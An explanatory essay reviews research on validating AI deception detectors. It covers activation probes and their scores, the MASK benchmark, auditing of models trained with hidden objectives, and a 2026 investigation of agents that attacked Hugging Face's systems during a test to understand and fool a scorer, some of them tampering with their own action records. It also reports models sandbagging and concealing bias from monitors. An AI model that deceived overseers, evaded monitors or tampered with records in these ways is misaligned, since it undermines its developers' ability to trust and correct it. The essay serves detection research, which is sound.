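AI developers would like a detector that warns them when a system is trying to deceive them. It could be a probe on the system's activations, a second model that reads its replies, or a set of follow-up questions. To validate it, developers need reliably labeled examples of the system deceiving someone and of it being honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has such examples yet.

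The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, are concerned with strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An example would be a model that deliberately did badly on a safety test so that its developers would release it. Mistakes don't count, and neither do false statements made without trying to mislead anyone. The researchers set aside flattery and similar habits, which can do harm, because developers can measure them and train them away. A strategic deceiver, by contrast, might behave well whenever it suspected that someone was measuring its behavior.

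Labeling a reply "strategic deception" therefore means making a claim about what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues describe three ways such labels can be wrong.

### Reflex or strategy

Biologists have a similar problem with animals. Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme from a 1986 book on deception edited by Mitchell and Thompson:

- Passive deception: a stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect can't stop it from doing so.
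- Conditioned deception: an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, or a dog learns that whining by the door gets it into the garden.
- Tactical deception: a poker player bluffs because of what they expect their opponent to believe.

Only tactical deception is strategic, but it can look exactly like a conditioned response. A dog that whines when it doesn't need to go out may want its owner to think it does, or it may be repeating what has worked before. The owner could test this by acting sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, that suggests a habit.

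The same question arises about a language model trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing critically about those applicants.

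Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take more experiments. Until someone runs them, if a detector doesn't flag these summaries, we can't tell whether it missed a deception or correctly ignored a habit.

### Acting a part

MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In one scenario, the model's instructions say that it is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and that nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the instructions. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. If Gemini was writing fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive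 anyone.

To test how realistic models judge such scenarios to be, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to receive each set of instructions in actual use. For comparison, they included instructions that developers had written for real applications. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the real instructions. The question itself might have made the models more likely to rate prompts as implausible, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK, but seldom for the real instructions.

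This is good evidence that the models can recognise the scenarios as artificial when asked. It is weaker evidence that Gemini had already recognised the scenario as artificial when it answered the President, though the novelistic details suggest that it had. A model that recognised a test might also have a reason to deceive the testers themselves, which would still be strategic deception.

A deceptive response can also be mislabeled as honest. In another MASK scenario, the model works for a church with a rodent problem, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. One model admitted that they did, but it also invented reassuring details, such as that the animals never came near the sanctuary. MASK counted the model as honest because the label covers only one statement per scenario. Smith and colleagues accept that this matters less for MASK's original purpose, comparing how often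 different models lie.

In a third kind of case, an apparent lie may be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. Researchers gave models a prompt in which the user says that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and asks for a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A competent deceiver wouldn't have explained this, although Smith and colleagues note that Gemma might have intended to deceive but failed to suppress its usual disclaimers.

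### Changing what a model believes

Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. If it gives a different answer there, they count that answer as a lie.

Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen. In an ordinary conversation it says it is Gemini, so the claim would count as a lie under the usual rule. But Gemini kept its new identity under normal questioning, and gave it up only after long interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety training. In the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough to bring back its normal identity. The researchers concluded that their instructions had probably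 changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen honest.

Gemini might instead have been following its instructions stubbornly. The researchers counter that when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it stopped pretending on request. This isn't conclusive, since an obedient model might treat "pretend" as an instruction it can stop following and "you are Qwen" as one it can't. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the right label is "deceptive", "obedient" or "honest".

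These difficulties arise because, as Dennett pointed out, observers can ascribe beliefs and desires only together. With an animal, they can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, they don't know what it wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs may change with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the model's statements are also its only behavior. Observers can catch a thief with the money after he denies taking it, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, they have only two statements, and it could believe either one.

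### What detectors achieve

Some detectors have nevertheless scored highly. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing, according to Haralambiev (2026) in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. Chughtai later co-wrote the critique with Smith and Nanda.

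Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers give a model a simple factual statement to say, for example about blue whales, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model had. It isn't given the last few words of the statement, so it can't succeed just by recognising a falsehood.

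In these examples, the labels "intends to deceive" and "has been told to act deceptively" apply to exactly the same cases, so only tests on other material could show which one the probe has learned. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on inside information and then has to answer its manager's questions about it. Smith and colleagues object that the model may be playing a character here too. If so, the two labels still agree, and a high score doesn't show which one the probe has learned.

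An invented example shows how much a mixed test set can hide. Suppose a probe always ranks role-played lies above honest replies, but can't tell strategic deception from honesty at all. If 92% of the positive examples are role-play and 8% are strategic deception, its AUROC will be

0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96.

The developers would see an excellent score even though the probe detects deceptive intent no better than chance. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the score is not evidence of discriminant validity.

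Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. They wrote dozens of alternative pairs of instructions for training the probes, including 16 that each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained with the original pair of instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 on average |
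| Best of the targeted probes for each test set, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on other examples from the same test set | at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets |

The high scores in the last row come from ordinary held-out validation, where each probe could use anything that distinguished the lies from the honest replies in its own set. Those scores alone therefore don't show that deception detection is nearly solved. The original probe was tested on unfamiliar material, and its results varied widely. It scored 0.984 on a set in which the model had been explicitly told to lie, and 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on one part of MASK.

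The 0.797 is higher than anyone could expect in practice, because it comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results. The choice wasn't all luck, though. When the researchers split each test set in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of all 16 kinds of deception, and the probe targeted at each kind beat the original probe on 12 of them. They therefore advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear most and train probes for those. This seems sensible for known kinds of deception, but a strategic deceiver might use a kind that nobody had targeted.

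The original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer in a scenario where the model was a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. In that case, the probe may have been detecting the pressure to lie rather than a lie. A probe trained on instructions about "overt lies" classified the same answer correctly.

Most of these results come from one small model, so they don't show that the larger model's probes would fail similarly. Still, the same method scored over 0.96 on deliberate underperformance in the larger model and only 0.518 in the smaller one.

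A probe trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't deny this. Methods developed on simple cases have often worked on harder ones. But developers would need evidence that the probe was reliable before they delayed a release because it flagged deception, and getting that evidence takes labelled examples of strategic deception, which nobody has.

Even with perfect labels, a detector would work only if the deceptions had something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may not represent it internally, because it chooses each move by a fresh search. There is some evidence of common features in language models, since the 16 targeted probes formed only four groups, and probes within each group had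 similar patterns of scores. Haralambiev adds that a probe for lying might not detect a model that believes its harmful aim is right.

### Known falsehoods and written reasoning

If strategic deception is too hard to label, researchers could instead try to detect any statement that a model knows to be false, because examples are much easier to get. A model can deceive with carefully chosen truths, but a detector of known falsehoods might still catch it if it had to answer follow-up questions, such as whether it had left anything out.

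Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but "knows to be false" still refers to a belief. If researchers train a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears, the model may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Role-play is also ambiguous. When a model knowingly plays an honest character in a story, one could say that everything it says is false because none of it happened, or that truth and falsehood don't apply to fiction.

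Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. If a model writes that it will hide something from the user, the label is usually clear. Replies without such a statement are harder to label. Suppose a model deceives people in 100 replies and writes down its intention in 60 of them. Labels based on its reasoning would count the other 40 as honest. A detector that only searched the reasoning for talk of deceiving people would get a perfect score. It would rank above a detector that caught all 100 deceptions, because 40 of those would be counted as false alarms.

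How serious this is depends on how much models can do without writing anything down. Smith and colleagues said in 2025 that the most sophisticated deceptions they knew of still relied on written reasoning, and that models did much worse at complex tasks without it. They acknowledged that researchers would be most likely to miss deceptions that involve no written reasoning. Future models might do more of their reasoning internally, or write it in a form that people can't read.

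### Planting a hidden objective

Researchers can also try to create the missing labels by training a model to have a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a training process in ways its designers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

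This is encouraging, but it involved only one model and four teams, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from invented documents reporting that the model behaved that way. All were then trained not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

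The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some models but generally did less well.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. A validation study that used only the easiest kind would therefore have reported more than twice the success rate of one that used only the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

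One tool pushed the models' activations in a direction associated with honesty. This lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A model's confession may therefore also be a poor label for testing a detector.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of their models as secretly wanting users to become attached to it. They know that its training conversations showed this behaviour, and they checked that the model behaved this way more often than an untrained one. Neither fact shows that the model wants anything. It might have learned to write affectionately in certain situations, as the dog might have learned to whine by the door. The definitions of intention discussed earlier suggest a further test, such as telling the model that the user is already attached and seeing whether its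 behaviour changes.

The concealment may also be a reflex, because the researchers trained it by showing the models replies that didn't reveal the hidden behaviours. It may also be role-play, because the models were playing a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Before they were trained not to confess, however, many of the models readily described their hidden behaviours when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that the models were aware of them.

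Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting beliefs would solve the labelling problem, but decided that it mostly replaces that problem with another, because researchers still have to check that a model has the belief they tried to give it. Training on invented documents sometimes fails to plant the belief, especially when it is implausible. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking it. They can get round this by planting a belief that affects other behaviour. For example, a model might believe that the user is a woman and answer accordingly, but refuse to say so.

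A planted objective is therefore a good label for what a model tends to do, but a much weaker label for intent. It also lets researchers test whether auditors can discover a tendency they don't know about.

### Inferring a motive after an incident

Researchers could instead study apparent deception that no one deliberately induced. Models that use tools and carry out long tasks leave more evidence than chatbots, because they take actions as well as produce text. But behavior in real situations has more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues also thought in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

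In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

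They based this judgement mainly on the agents' own words. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. Many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so legitimate solutions were of little use to them.

The agents' beliefs were as important to the explanation as their aims. Some agents kept working on the scorer after finding answers that it would apparently have accepted, which would be hard to explain if they had known this. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers. METR believes that they were wrong about this. Without the written reasoning, an observer might have inferred a different motive from the same actions.

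METR acknowledged limits in its evidence. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their data left out a small part of the activity of the agents under investigation, and some of those agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The tampering METR found was small in scale, and the agents did not seem inclined to alter their chains of thought, which makes the recorded reasoning more credible than it might have been. But the investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, so they couldn't change its situation to see whether it would still have attacked. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for distinguishing strategy from reflex.

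The word "seemed" is therefore about right. The evidence for the motive is much better than a single role-play transcript could provide, because it connects what many agents wrote with what they did. But the motive is still inferred, as it would be if an annotator had labeled the intent.

### Detecting lies by people

Researchers have tried for decades to detect lies automatically from what people say or write. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this work. They combined the results of 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer methods have hardly improved on this, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

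They also compared studies by how the researchers knew who was lying. The estimated accuracies below adjust for other differences between the studies. They are higher than 74.4% partly because many datasets contain unequal numbers of lies and truths, which makes guessing easier.

| Source of the labels | Example | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can verify each statement | Describing a video that the researchers have seen | 82.2% |
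| Researchers assign people to lie or tell the truth, but can't verify what they say | Describing a real or invented past experience | 87.9% |
| Researchers infer who lied from other evidence | Using a court's decision to label testimony | 77.0% |

Accuracy was 5.7 points higher in studies with unverifiable labels than in studies with verifiable ones. This is only an association, and other differences between the studies may explain part of it. Researchers who chose between these kinds of study by their scores would have preferred the one with less trustworthy labels. Loconte and colleagues suggest that telling people to lie or be truthful may separate the two groups more cleanly than real life does. People told to lie often borrow from true memories, and people told to be truthful sometimes include false details. The label records the instruction, as it does for probes trained on models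 told to pretend.

Only 12.46% of the reports used labels that researchers could verify. About a quarter used one group of datasets in which the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on another site. A model can do well on these by recognising where a review came from, just as a network can identify cats by detecting sofas. Researchers tested only about 24% of the models on a different dataset from the one used in training, and estimated accuracy was 4.7 points lower in those tests.

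One advantage of human research is that if someone watches a video of a red car and then says the car was blue, we can usually assume they know it was red, so we can learn a good deal about whether they are lying by checking whether the statement is true. Researchers can check a language model's statements just as easily, but the experiment with Gemini and Qwen suggests that they can't safely assume they know what the model believes.

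### A test without labels

Smith and colleagues conclude that none of the workarounds is enough alone, but they don't think the task is hopeless. Biologists have found convincing cases of tactical deception in some animals, and Smith and colleagues expect that people could identify it in AI systems too, if it occurs. They recommend checking existing benchmarks for role-play and changed beliefs, and studying how a model's beliefs persist across contexts.

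They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying well. If neither has a lie detector, or both do, each should win about half the time. If only one has a detector and it works, that player should win more often. Over 400 games, a player with a useless detector would have only about a one-in-forty chance of winning more than 55%, so a clearly higher share would be good evidence that the detector helps.

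The game would have to be chosen carefully. In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves and have to lie about it, so a detector could succeed by recognising who has that role without detecting any lies. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on variations of the game and on related games. They also found that current models may struggle to lie well unless they can write down their reasoning first. Anyone reading that reasoning could probably spot the lies easily, so the researchers would need to show that a detector based on the model's internals does better than reading the reasoning.
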